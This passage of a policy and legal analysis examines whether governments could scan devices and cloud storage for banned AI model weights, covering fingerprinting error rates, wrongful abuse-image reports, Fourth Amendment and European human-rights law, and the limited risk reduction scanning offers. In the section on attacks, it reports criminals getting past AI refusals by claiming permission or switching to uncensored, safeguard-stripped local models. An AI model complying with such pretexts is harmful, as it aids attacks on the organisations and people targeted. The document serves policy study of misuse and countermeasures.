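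A government is unlikely to deliberately ban a model that Apple or Google ships to millions of customers. A scanner is more likely to mistake such a model for a banned one. Google has said that its open-weight model Gemma 3n has the same architecture as a newer generation of Gemini Nano. If someone altered Gemma 3n and a government banned the altered version, a scanner that relied on architecture might report phones that came with Gemini Nano. An error on even 1 per cent of a billion devices would produce 10 million reports, far more than in the worst row of the table. The authorities could prevent most such errors by testing the list against popular products before using it and by exempting the exact files that manufacturers distribute.

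### What researchers have measured

Most methods for identifying related models, often called fingerprinting, come from research on protecting developers' models from copying. Researchers have tested them on hundreds of models at most and have usually counted any descendant of the original as a correct match. That suits a developer who wants to prove copying, but many of those matches would be false positives for a scanner that had to distinguish a banned model from its lawful relatives.

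Some methods plant a mark in the model before release, usually by training it to give a particular answer to a secret prompt. *FPEdit* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 0 per cent on four models with between 6 and 8 billion parameters. But that test measured how often ordinary questions accidentally set off the secret answer, not how often the method would wrongly identify an unrelated model as marked. The mark became harder to detect as the researchers merged in more of an unmarked model.

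*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that its marks still worked after quantisation. Most also survived fine-tuning on two public datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical conversations. This durability helps detection, but a lawful model built from a marked one would also keep the mark.

Planted marks would be of limited use in enforcing a ban. The developer has to add them before publishing the weights, so they can't be added to models already on people's disks, and a criminal who builds an illegal model has no reason to add one. Checking for a mark also requires running the model, and many devices that store a model can't run it.

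Other methods use characteristics that a model already has. *SELF* (2025) calculates a distance between two models from their weights and treats anything below 24 as a sign that they are related. When the researchers compared Meta's Llama 2 with six fine-tuned versions, all the distances were below 13. HuRef, the earlier method by Zeng and colleagues, missed some of those versions. *SELF* also recognised pruned models, which have had some of their parameters removed, and linked EvoLLM-JP to its parent models. Six fine-tuned versions of one model are a small sample, and tests on related models can't show how often a method would wrongly match unrelated ones.

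*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested how often its method matched an altered model to the wrong base model, which it counted as a false positive. The test used five base models with between 135 million and 8 billion parameters, and about 700 versions of them that other people had trained further or compressed. The paper reports a false-positive rate near zero.

An error rate near zero in a test of that size can still be far too high for mass scanning. If a method makes no mistakes in n independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/n. For 700 tests that limit is about 0.4 per cent, which would allow up to 4 million wrong reports if a billion devices each held one model. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without an error, more than the number of models Hugging Face listed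 in late 2025. The 700 versions also came from only five originals, so they are weaker evidence than 700 unrelated models would be.

*Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) sorts models into families. It leaves better support for GGUF and other compressed formats, which are common on home computers, to future work. Even a perfect classifier of this type would identify only a model's family, so if the government had banned one member, the classifier could not distinguish it from the lawful ones.

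### Half the reports to German police

Searches for child abuse images show how imperfect detection performs on a large scale. American internet companies report suspected material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which forwards cases that concern Germany to the German federal police (BKA). The BKA received 205,728 of these reports in 2024, according to a joint press release by the police, the interior ministry and the government's commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Staff who reviewed the reports found that 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law and 99,375, or 48 per cent, were not.

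The figures for 2023 were similar. A Bundestag paper gives 89,336 relevant reports, about half of that year's total. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, found that by June 2026 the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day, roughly half of them not criminally relevant.

The scanning software's false-positive rate per file could be very low even though half the reports led nowhere, because the companies check vast numbers of files and report only a tiny fraction of them. Given the base-rate calculation, we would expect this result from a search for something rare.

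Not every irrelevant report was a software error. BDK, the German detectives' union, says that many investigations begin with technical detection in messaging services, email accounts and cloud storage, but that users and company staff can also report material. Some of the irrelevant reports probably concerned pictures that are legal in Germany but that an American company had to report. The people in the reported pictures lose privacy whatever the reason for the report. Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left party member of the Bundestag, objects that the unnecessary reports intrude especially on the intimate lives of minors, whom the system is meant to protect.

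A wrong report about model weights would usually expose less than one about an intimate photo, because a person who opened the file would see only numbers. The investigation that followed would do more harm than the exposure itself.

### The father whose photos Google reported

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infected genitals for a medical consultation. His phone copied the pictures to his Google account, where Google's software flagged them as possible child abuse. Google disabled the account and reported him. The New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes the case and identifies him only as Mark.

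Police obtained warrants for everything in Mark's account. Gizmodo lists his messages, photos, videos, internet searches and location data. The investigation lasted nearly ten months, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*, and concluded that no crime had occurred. Google had already rejected Mark's appeal without explanation. He appealed again with the police report, and Google refused again. He lost his emails, his contacts and pictures of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google provided his mobile service.

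Human review did not prevent any of this. Google had employees look at flagged pictures before reporting them, and the company later said its reviewers had not noticed a rash or redness. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, employees also looked through Mark's whole collection of family photos. A father in Houston had the same experience at almost the same time, after a paediatrician asked for pictures. Police cleared him too, but he lost the email account he was using in the middle of buying a house.

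Two cases can't establish an error rate. IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022) notes that Google filed more than 600,000 reports in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts. Most of those reports may have been correct. But both fathers were cleared only because police investigated, and even then Google did not restore Mark's account.

### Correct matches to lawful copies

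In Mark's case the software correctly recognised a picture of a naked child, but neither the software nor the reviewer had information about why he took it. A scanner for model weights would have the same problem. Even a correct match can lead to an innocent person, because some people would have the banned model lawfully.

Researchers are the clearest example. A wide ban would need exemptions, like those in the British Act, for laboratories that study dangerous models. Tech Against Terrorism, which tested two models with their safeguards removed, might need one. Other people would still be within the period the law allowed for deleting copies, or would have a defence, such as having received the file without asking for it. If 2,000 of the 10,000 devices in the earlier calculation belonged to licensed researchers, a scanner that made no matching errors and detected 90 per cent of copies would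 still produce about 1,800 reports of lawful possession.

A government could keep a register of licensed devices for the scanner to ignore, but a thief could use the register to find the banned weights. Giving each researcher a digitally signed permit would be safer, because the scanner could check it on the device without a central list. Permits would work for institutions with a few known computers, but they would not help someone whose defence depended on what they knew or how the file reached them, which only an investigation can establish.

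### What review and appeal could repair

Someone would have to check the reports before the police acted on them. If each check took an hour, a million wrong reports would occupy about 570 full-time staff for a year. Abelson and colleagues expect automated scanning for abuse images to produce so many reports that companies or police would have to sort them by hand. They warn that without human screening, a threshold strict enough to keep the number of reports manageable would miss most serious cases. A threshold like Apple's 30 matches would not suit a search for a single file.

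A second automatic test could remove many accidental matches with little effort. If it wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 of them, and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, it would reduce a million false reports to about 1,000. But the two tests' errors would often be related. A lawful model with the same parent as the banned one might resemble it under both tests, and reviewers would then have to run the model to find out whether it had the prohibited abilities.

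Mistakes about models would be easier to correct than mistakes about family photos in one respect, because many people may have exactly the same lawful model. Once a reviewer has cleared it, the authorities can add its hash to a list of exceptions and withdraw every report about it. This would work only if each report named the banned model that the software had matched and the owner could challenge the match. Google gave Mark no explanation when it rejected his appeal, which left him little to argue against.

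The authorities could also tell the owner about a match and allow time for a reply before they seized a device or closed an account. A guilty owner could then delete the model. In a child abuse case, deletion might destroy evidence of a serious crime, but it is part of what a ban on weights is meant to achieve. Someone planning an attack might instead move the model to a disconnected drive, so police would need a way to act at once when they had other evidence of danger.

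Appeals also need a deadline and a decision-maker who did not make the original mistake. Flokinet told the BKA within two hours that its notice was wrong. The BKA withdrew it later that week, after Meister, a journalist, had sent the agency questions about the case. Most people falsely reported for having a banned model would not have a journalist's help.

A successful appeal can reopen an account or return a laptop, but it can't restore a person's privacy once an investigator has read their messages, searches and location history, as happened to Mark. Limiting the first check to the suspected model file would prevent much of that harm, because reviewers can compare weights without opening anything else on the device.

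## What constitutional and human rights law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant. A judge may grant one only on probable cause, a fair probability that the evidence is in the place they want to search. Nobody could show probable cause against every owner of a computer. The best legal argument for scanning is that a contraband-only search, which reveals only whether an illegal item is present, isn't a search in the constitutional sense and so doesn't require probable cause.

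### From drug dogs to hashes

In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents had a dog sniff a traveller's luggage at a New York airport. The Supreme Court reasoned that the sniff was not a search because the bag stayed closed and the sniff disclosed only whether it held narcotics. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Court applied the same reasoning to a car that police had stopped for speeding. It held that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing contraband, so the officers did not need to suspect the driver of carrying drugs.

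Later that year Richard Salgado, a former federal computer-crime prosecutor, applied these cases to computers in a short essay, *Fourth Amendment Search and the Power of the Hash*. Forensic software can check the hashes of a disk's files against a list of known abuse images and show the investigator only the matches. Salgado suggested that this might not count as a search either, as long as the list contained only contraband. He wrote mainly about computers that investigators already held. Ku (2018) went further in *Hash Searches and the Expectation of Privacy*, arguing that existing exceptions to the warrant rule would let the government run hash searches across large cloud databases.

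Exact hashing is much more accurate than a drug-sniffing dog. *Fourth Amendment — Canine Sniffs* (2026), a Harvard Law Review comment, cites an experiment in which 13 to 18 per cent of trained police dogs' alerts to three drugs were false. If a dog is accurate enough under the Fourth Amendment, an exact hash should be too. The case for approximate matching is more doubtful because it makes more mistakes. Simmons's *The Two Unanswered Questions of Illinois v. Caballes* lists how accurate a technique must be among the questions the Court left open.

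The Supreme Court has never applied the doctrine to a computer. *What is Fourth Amendment contraband?* notes that the justices had applied it to only two methods, drug dogs and a chemical test for narcotics. When the Court approved the chemical test in 1984, Justice William Brennan objected that the same reasoning would let police put a cocaine detector on a street corner and scan everyone who walked past. A scanner on every computer would do much the same inside people's homes.

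### Authority against the argument

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents outside a house used a thermal camera to look for heat from marijuana grow lamps. The Court held that this was a search. It later distinguished the camera from a drug-sniffing dog because a camera can also reveal lawful activity, such as someone taking a bath. A scanner that kept the hashes of lawful files on the device and reported only matches would be more like the dog. That defence would fail if the scanner sent file names or unmatched hashes to the authorities.

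Courts disagree about whether the dog-sniff cases apply to homes. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled against police who had brought a dog onto a porch, on the ground that they had intruded on the owner's property. Three justices would also have found a violation of privacy, and four thought there was none. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Virginia allowed a sniff at an apartment door, reasoning that the contraband rule applies everywhere. *Fourth Amendment — Canine Sniffs* criticises that decision for ignoring the home's special status, which other appeals courts have recognised.

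The property argument is especially damaging to device scanning, and it applies even if the scanner never makes a mistake. *Demystifying Hash Searches*, a note in the Stanford Law Review, argues that even if a hash search resembles a dog sniff, *Jardines* forbids police to use a hash search to look for evidence outside the scope of their warrant. A compulsory scanner intrudes on property more than a dog on a porch does, because it runs inside the owner's machine and the owner may not remove it. For a similar reason, the Court held in 2012 that attaching a tracking device to a suspect's car was a search.

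One trial court has rejected Salgado's conclusion. In *United States v. Crist* (2008), an examiner in Pennsylvania hashed every file on a man's computer without a warrant. Prosecutors said nobody had looked at any files, but the court held that hashing the files had opened the whole drive to the government and was a search. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. The Supreme Court's decision in *Riley v. California* (2014) carries more weight, although it did not involve hashing. Police may search the pockets of someone they arrest, but the Court required a warrant to search the person's phone because phones hold so much private information. The Court may be just as reluctant to apply a rule about suitcases to computers.

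### When some owners may lawfully keep the file

The contraband argument depends on a match always revealing something illegal. That was no longer true of a drug dog's alert in *People v. McKnight* (2019). Colorado had legalised small amounts of marijuana for adults, but the dog, trained before the change, alerted to marijuana as well as to drugs that were still illegal. The state's Supreme Court held that the dog's sniff was a search under the state constitution, because it could reveal lawful possession, and that police needed probable cause before using the dog.

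A scanner for banned weights would have Kilo's problem if the law exempted many owners, such as every business or everyone still within a deadline for deleting copies. A few exemptions would probably matter less, since the Supreme Court has treated cocaine as contraband even though some doctors may lawfully keep it for medical use. Digital permits for researchers would also reduce the problem.

### Why voluntary scanning escapes the Fourth Amendment

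The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company that searches its customers' files on its own initiative does not violate it. Police may then look at what the company has already seen. This private-search rule comes from a 1984 case in which FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents.

American law on child abuse images is based on this distinction. As the D.C. Circuit explained in *United States v. Johnson* (2026), no law requires Google to look for such images, but Google must report any it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The centre is a private non-profit organisation, but the Fourth Amendment still applies to it. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email, and an analyst at the centre opened the email and all four images. Neil Gorsuch,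 then an appeals judge, wrote that the centre was a governmental entity and that it had searched more than AOL had.

Regional federal appeals courts now disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file when only software has matched it. The Ninth, Second and Fourth Circuits, based in San Francisco, New York and Virginia, require one. The Ninth Circuit ruled first, in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), reasoning that an officer who opens an image learns what it shows, which he could not know from the match alone. The Second Circuit agreed in *United States v. Maher* (2024) and added that Google's terms of service did not justify the search. The Fourth Circuit, which had allowed the dog sniff, held in March 2026 that people can expect privacy in files they store on Google Drive. Three other appeals courts require no warrant after an exact match. The most recent of them to rule, the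 Eleventh Circuit, reasoned in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) that the officer learned nothing materially new by looking at the file.

All six rulings concerned exact matches. The software in the D.C. Circuit case also flags altered videos, but the judges knew of no court that had applied the private-search rule to an inexact match, and they declined to do so. They assumed that the detective had needed a warrant, and upheld the conviction because he had later relied in good faith on a magistrate's advice. The court in Maher's case also upheld his conviction on good-faith grounds. As long as the law remains unsettled, courts could therefore still imprison people on evidence from unlawful scans.

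The disagreement matters less for model weights, because an officer who opens the file sees only numbers, and a reliable exact match would normally be enough for a warrant. It matters more whether the company was acting for the government when it searched.

### Why an order to scan might not escape it

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that private railways acted as instruments of the government when federal rules made them test workers for alcohol and drugs after serious accidents. It took the same view of tests that the rules merely permitted, because officials had removed legal obstacles to the testing and wanted the results. A law that made Apple or Google scan for banned models would bring their scans under the Fourth Amendment in the same way.

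Strong government pressure, even without a law, might also make a company the government's agent. Companies have their own reasons to look for abuse images, and the Eleventh Circuit mentions the legal and reputational risks of hosting them. They have much less reason to search a customer's private backup for an AI model. If a company began doing so only because officials asked, defendants would have a good argument that it was acting as the government's agent.

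A compulsory search can still be lawful if it is reasonable. The Court upheld the railway tests without requiring suspicion of any particular worker, because the tests served public safety rather than ordinary prosecution. But in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), it struck down roadblocks where police walked drug dogs around every car. Stopping the drivers was a seizure, even though the sniff was not a search, and the roadblocks' main purpose was ordinary crime control. The Court added that the Constitution would almost certainly allow a suitably limited roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack.

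That exception is the most promising precedent for someone who shares Bostrom's fears. A short scan for one model might qualify if there were credible evidence that someone was using it to prepare a pandemic. A permanent scan against a growing list would be much harder to defend, especially if it mainly led to prosecutions. A scanner that deleted the file and reported nobody would look less like crime control, but it would also leave a would-be attacker free.

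### Searching many accounts for an unknown suspect

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* is the most important recent ruling on searches that begin without a suspect. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's location records of every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. Google first produced anonymous records for 19 users. Police narrowed these to nine and then three, and Google named those three, including Okello Chatrie. On 29 June 2026 the Court held that obtaining his records was a search, even though they covered only two hours and Google held them.

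The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing the data with Google. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected this and compared the data to the emails, documents and photographs that people keep on Google's servers and reasonably regard as their own. The comparison was not necessary to the decision, but lower courts will probably follow it. A government that wanted to search private cloud drives for weights could not justify the search on the grounds that the customer had chosen to upload them.

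The government also pointed out that Chatrie's records did not show him going home. Kagan replied that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds". This seems to defeat the contraband argument, but its defenders can reply that the location records could have revealed private matters and happened not to, whereas an exact hash search is limited in advance to listed files. The Supreme Court did not overrule *Place* or *Caballes*.

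A warrant might make such a search lawful, but the Court left the validity of Chatrie's warrant to the appeals court. If police asked a judge to make Google check every account for one banned model, a warrant that gave the file's hash would be very precise about what they wanted. It would also leave officers little of the discretion that was Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's main objection to the later stages of the search in Chatrie's case. The difficulty would be probable cause, which depends on what counts as the place searched. If Google's whole database is one place, a popular model is almost certainly somewhere in it. If each account is a separate place and one in 10,000 holds the model, the police have far too little evidence to search any of them.

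Legal experts disagree about how to measure such a search. The law professor Orin Kerr argues in "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment" (final version, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the size of a search depends on the information a filter is set to expose to people, not the amount of data that passes through it. On his view, a hash search of a billion accounts could be small. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch took a broader view in *Chatrie*. He regards the location records as Chatrie's property and wrote that the government searched them when it compelled Google to go through them. By that reasoning, an order to check every cloud drive would be a search of every customer's property.

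A general scan for prohibited weights would also have a weaker factual basis than the search in *Chatrie*. The police in that case knew that someone had committed a robbery, and where and when. Police scanning for weights would be searching to find out whether anyone had committed a crime.

### Whether the government can ban possession at home

If the Constitution protects a person's right to keep a model, the model's weights are not contraband and the comparison with drug dogs fails. The First Amendment sometimes protects private possession as well as speech. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a man's house for evidence of illegal betting found obscene films. The Supreme Court held that the state could not punish him merely for having them at home, even though it could punish people who sold such films.

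The Court added in a footnote that governments could still ban the possession of narcotics, firearms and stolen goods. It also said that compelling reasons might justify bans on possessing some recorded material, and cited a law against keeping defence information that could injure the United States. Such reasons would apply much more strongly to a model that could guide someone through making a pandemic virus than they did to Stanley's films.

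*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) upheld a ban on possessing child sexual abuse images at home. The Court distinguished *Stanley* because Georgia had been trying to control what people thought, whereas Ohio was protecting children. It reasoned that the images are a lasting record of a child's abuse and that punishing possession reduces the market for them. Only part of this reasoning applies to model weights. A ban on possessing a general-purpose model might also reduce demand, as MacCarthy expects, but its weights are not a record of anyone's abuse.

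The Court confirmed that limit in 2002, when it struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images that looked like child abuse but involved no real child. The justices thought the link between such images and actual abuse was too indirect to justify the ban. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children at home, and prosecutors appealed. That case concerned a model's output, but an American version of the British offence, which covers the generator itself, would also raise the question of whether weights are speech.

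The debate usually starts from the case of Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s despite export controls. Courts agreed with him that source code was speech, but the government changed its rules before the case produced a final ruling on appeal. An article in Lawfare argues that model weights are different because people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work only as instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare article replies that language models have a strong claim to protection as pure speech because they model expressive activity. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, was written by people who disagreed about whether California's proposed safety law was good policy but all thought the free-speech objection to it was weak.

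The narrower view of weights seems more persuasive for possession, because most people keep a model in order to run it. Even if weights are speech, courts have allowed more regulation of code that does something than of books. In 2001 a New York appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did. A ban on one model that tests had shown to be exceptionally dangerous would therefore have a reasonable chance in court. A ban as broad as the Sanders–Casar bill would be easier to challenge, because it would cover models many people use for writing and research.

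In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks the First Amendment status of weights is unclear, but wants any licensing system for them to include free-speech protections anyway. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, shows what these protections could look like. The Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to stop a film, to go to court and prove that the First Amendment did not protect it. Similar rules for a list of banned models would require officials to justify each entry before a judge.

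### Proportionality in Europe

European judges rely less on the definition of a search. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including Britain, protects private life, home and correspondence. A government may interfere with these only under a clear law, for a legitimate purpose such as public safety, and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets a similar test. Judges ask whether a measure can achieve its purpose, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to people's rights.

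A contraband-only design would help a European government only as evidence that the interference was mild. The government would still have to show why it needed to scan people it did not suspect. Warrants, chip controls and checks on DNA orders would weaken its case unless it could show that they were not enough.

Europe's two top courts both allow some mass surveillance. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security. It ruled against Britain because the safeguards were too weak. Among other faults, no independent body had authorised the interception, and warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use. A scanning law would need at least the oversight Britain lacked, applied to its list of prohibited models.

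The EU's Court of Justice is stricter. In 2020 it held that governments could order companies to keep everyone's communications records only during a real and serious threat to national security that was present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. Those records show who contacted whom but not what they said. In an earlier case, the court held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, which no public benefit can justify. It is still debatable whether an automatic check that reports only matches amounts to such access.

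### The ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general obligation on online services to monitor what their users store or to look for illegal activity. The Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this rule in 2012, when a Belgian music-rights society wanted the social network Netlog to filter all its users' files for copyright infringement. The court refused to order the filter, partly because it might block lawful material.

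The EU Court of Justice allows narrower orders aimed at specific content. In 2019 it held that an Austrian court could make Facebook remove posts identical to one already judged defamatory, and also equivalent posts if Facebook did not have to assess them independently. An order to find exact copies of one banned model could be defended on the same basis, although it would mean checking every customer's files. Approximate matching would be harder to defend, because in a 2022 case about copyright filters the court warned that filters that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression.

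The ban covers online services, so it does not directly protect files that never leave a computer. EU lawmakers can also create exceptions to it, as the Commission tried to do with Chat Control, but any exception would still have to comply with the Charter.

### Weakening encryption for everyone

The strongest European ruling on encryption is *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). In 2017 Russia's security service ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram said it could not do this without creating a weakness that would affect all users, and a Russian court fined it. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights by the time of the judgment, but the court could still rule on earlier events.

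The judges unanimously found a violation of Article 8. They accepted that weakening end-to-end encryption for a few suspects would weaken it for all users, including people who posed no threat, and held that this was disproportionate. They also noted that investigators had other methods. The reasoning would apply directly to any law that made companies redesign encrypted storage so they could search it for model weights. British courts must take the judgment into account, although it does not strictly bind them.

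The judges in *Podchasov* objected chiefly to the effect on people who were not under suspicion, and a compulsory scanner would also affect every user. A government could reply that device scanning leaves the encryption intact, an argument the court has not ruled on.

### Borders

Governments have much more freedom to search at borders. Donohue cites the US Supreme Court's statement that officials may conduct routine border searches without probable cause or a warrant. She identifies two accepted reasons for such broad powers. One is to collect customs duties and keep out contraband, and the other is to control which travellers are admitted.

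American appeals courts disagree about how far this extends to phones and laptops. In *United States v. Cano* (2019), the court based in San Francisco held that officers may search a phone by hand without suspicion, but only for digital contraband. It also held that a forensic search requires reasonable suspicion that the phone contains contraband. Child abuse images are the usual example. If Congress banned the possession of a model, its weights could qualify too, and a quick scan that reported only matches would suit the rule. A Boston appeals court rejected *Cano*'s limit to contraband in 2021 and lets officers search for other evidence. An Atlanta court had already held that even a forensic search needs no suspicion.

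European travellers have more protection. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a British counter-terrorism power because it lacked adequate safeguards. The power let officers question and search people at ports without suspicion. Britain's newer power to scan devices for abuse images requires reasonable grounds to suspect that the device contains them.

American border officers searched about 47,000 devices in the 2024 financial year, roughly one for every 9,000 travellers. Scanning far more devices for a banned model might be lawful, but it would mainly catch people who had forgotten they had the file or did not know about the ban, because anyone else could upload the weights before leaving home and download them on arrival.

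## How much danger scanning would remove

Even a lawful, accurate scan may prevent very little harm. Someone who loses one model may find another just as useful, and most people who keep a banned model would never have hurt anyone with it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied this kind of reasoning to open-weight models. They define marginal risk as the risk that open models add to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already create. If an open model's information about a dangerous virus is also on Wikipedia, the model adds little risk. They first name the threat and the likely attacker, then describe the risks and defences that would exist without open models. After that, they look for evidence of extra risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and set out the remaining uncertainty. They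 checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete by this standard.

The same comparison applies to countermeasures. The marginal risk reduction from scanning is the harm it would prevent beyond what the ban, ordinary policing and controls on companies would prevent alone.

### A rough calculation

The share of serious AI misuse that scanning prevents is roughly

D × R × T × N

D (dependence) is the share of harm that people cause with privately held copies of banned models. R (reach) is the share of those people whose copy the scanner checks in a form it can recognise. T (timing) is the chance that a match leads to action before the harm occurs. N (need) is the chance that the person has no substitute for the lost model.

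Suppose half of serious misuse depends on private copies, a scan reaches a fifth of the people responsible, half of the matches come in time, and half of those people have no substitute. Scanning would then prevent 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 per cent, of the harm.

Nobody has measured these four numbers. Because they are multiplied together, doubling any of them doubles the result, and if one is close to zero, so is the result. In this example, reach matters most because it has the most room to improve. Raising it to 1 would prevent 12.5 per cent of the harm, while raising any of the others to 1 would prevent only 5 per cent. Even a scanner that found every copy in time would prevent no more than 25 per cent. Better software can improve reach and timing, but it can't change how many attackers use private copies or what else they could use.

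All four numbers have to be weighted by harm, not by the number of people. If a scan reached nine-tenths of the people who keep a banned model, but the other tenth caused nearly all the damage, its reach weighted by harm would be close to zero.

### Attacks with and without private copies

A case from November 2026 gives supporters of scanning some of their best evidence. *BOSSAI*, a report by the security company Acronis, describes one person in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents to attack hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The operator breached universities and emergency services and obtained medical data. Commercial models helped to build the system but repeatedly refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them. Chinese open-weight models also refused. The operator then turned to locally run models with their safeguards removed, the kind of files a scanner might find.

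The local models were less effective and made many mistakes, so the commercial models' refusals had already limited the damage. Acronis says it is unclear whether a forged authorisation letter would have changed the commercial models' answers.

Other criminals got what they wanted with less effort. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, studied logs that cloud-based AI tools had left on criminals' computers. Most of the time, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. In one case, a model refused and the criminal switched to an uncensored version, which complied. The logs cover only people who used cloud services, so they can't show how many others worked only with private copies of models.

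Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a similar limitation, because a company can see only the misuse of its own service. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, weapons development and biological misuse, some of them by suspected state-sponsored groups. All of these operations used Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public, so searching private storage would not have prevented them. But some of the people Anthropic bans may move to private copies of models.

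An attacker can also use an open-weight model without storing it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the Russia-linked group APT28 used malware that queried open models on Hugging Face to generate commands for collecting a victim's files. Hugging Face could cut off that access, but a scan of the attackers' disks might have found no weights. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes criminals who built an AI agent to take over other people's poorly protected models, whose weights may be legal where they are stored.

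A dependence of one half could therefore easily be too high for cyberattacks, but it is more plausible for sexual images. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models posed a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could train them on a particular person and remove the safeguards. The Internet Watch Foundation reported in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed to make child abuse images offline. The foundation found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024.

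The evidence on biology comes mostly from tests of what models can do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and cyber tasks, and refused none of the tasks that could help an attacker. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025) notes that a high-end desktop computer can run Evo, a 7-billion-parameter model that generates new DNA sequences.

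Two studies that Kapoor and colleagues cited in 2024 found that language models gave little more help with a biological attack than the internet did, but the models have improved greatly since. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The share of biological danger that depends on AI models could be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

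### How quickly other models catch up

Removing a private copy reduces danger most when no other available model can do the same things, and that rarely lasts long. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the network attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

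Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap in cyber ability of six to seven months in October 2026, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. Epoch AI uses a different measure, so its estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again. It also found that the gap across all abilities averaged four months from January to May.

A gap of a few months can still make a large difference to an attacker. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, ran preliminary tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of that summer's dispute. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once and scored 32 per cent on a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But it never managed to run its own code in 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. CAISI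 had switched off the closed models' safeguards for the test, which ordinary customers can't do.

Open-weight models soon became useful for some attacks of this kind. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models to find software flaws, but their judgement that the marginal risk was low is now out of date.

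The gap between closed and open-weight models weakens the case for scanning in two ways. An attacker who can get past a closed model's safeguards has a better tool than any open-weight model. And if a government bans today's best open-weight model, a developer abroad will probably publish one as good within months. The banned model may therefore be obsolete by the time scanners are on everyone's devices.

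### What people can run at home

Almost no home users can run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes even when compressed, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. It can run on fewer chips. AMD says eight of its data-centre chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the model. Hobbyists have estimated that the cheapest practical private set-up would link 16 small desktop machines and cost about $100,000.

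A scan of ordinary laptops would therefore find very few people able to use Kimi K3. Checks on hardware also have limits, since Scher regards a group of chips less powerful than eight H100s as effectively undetectable. Such a group could not hold Kimi K3, but it could run the compressed version of Reflection AI's Beam.

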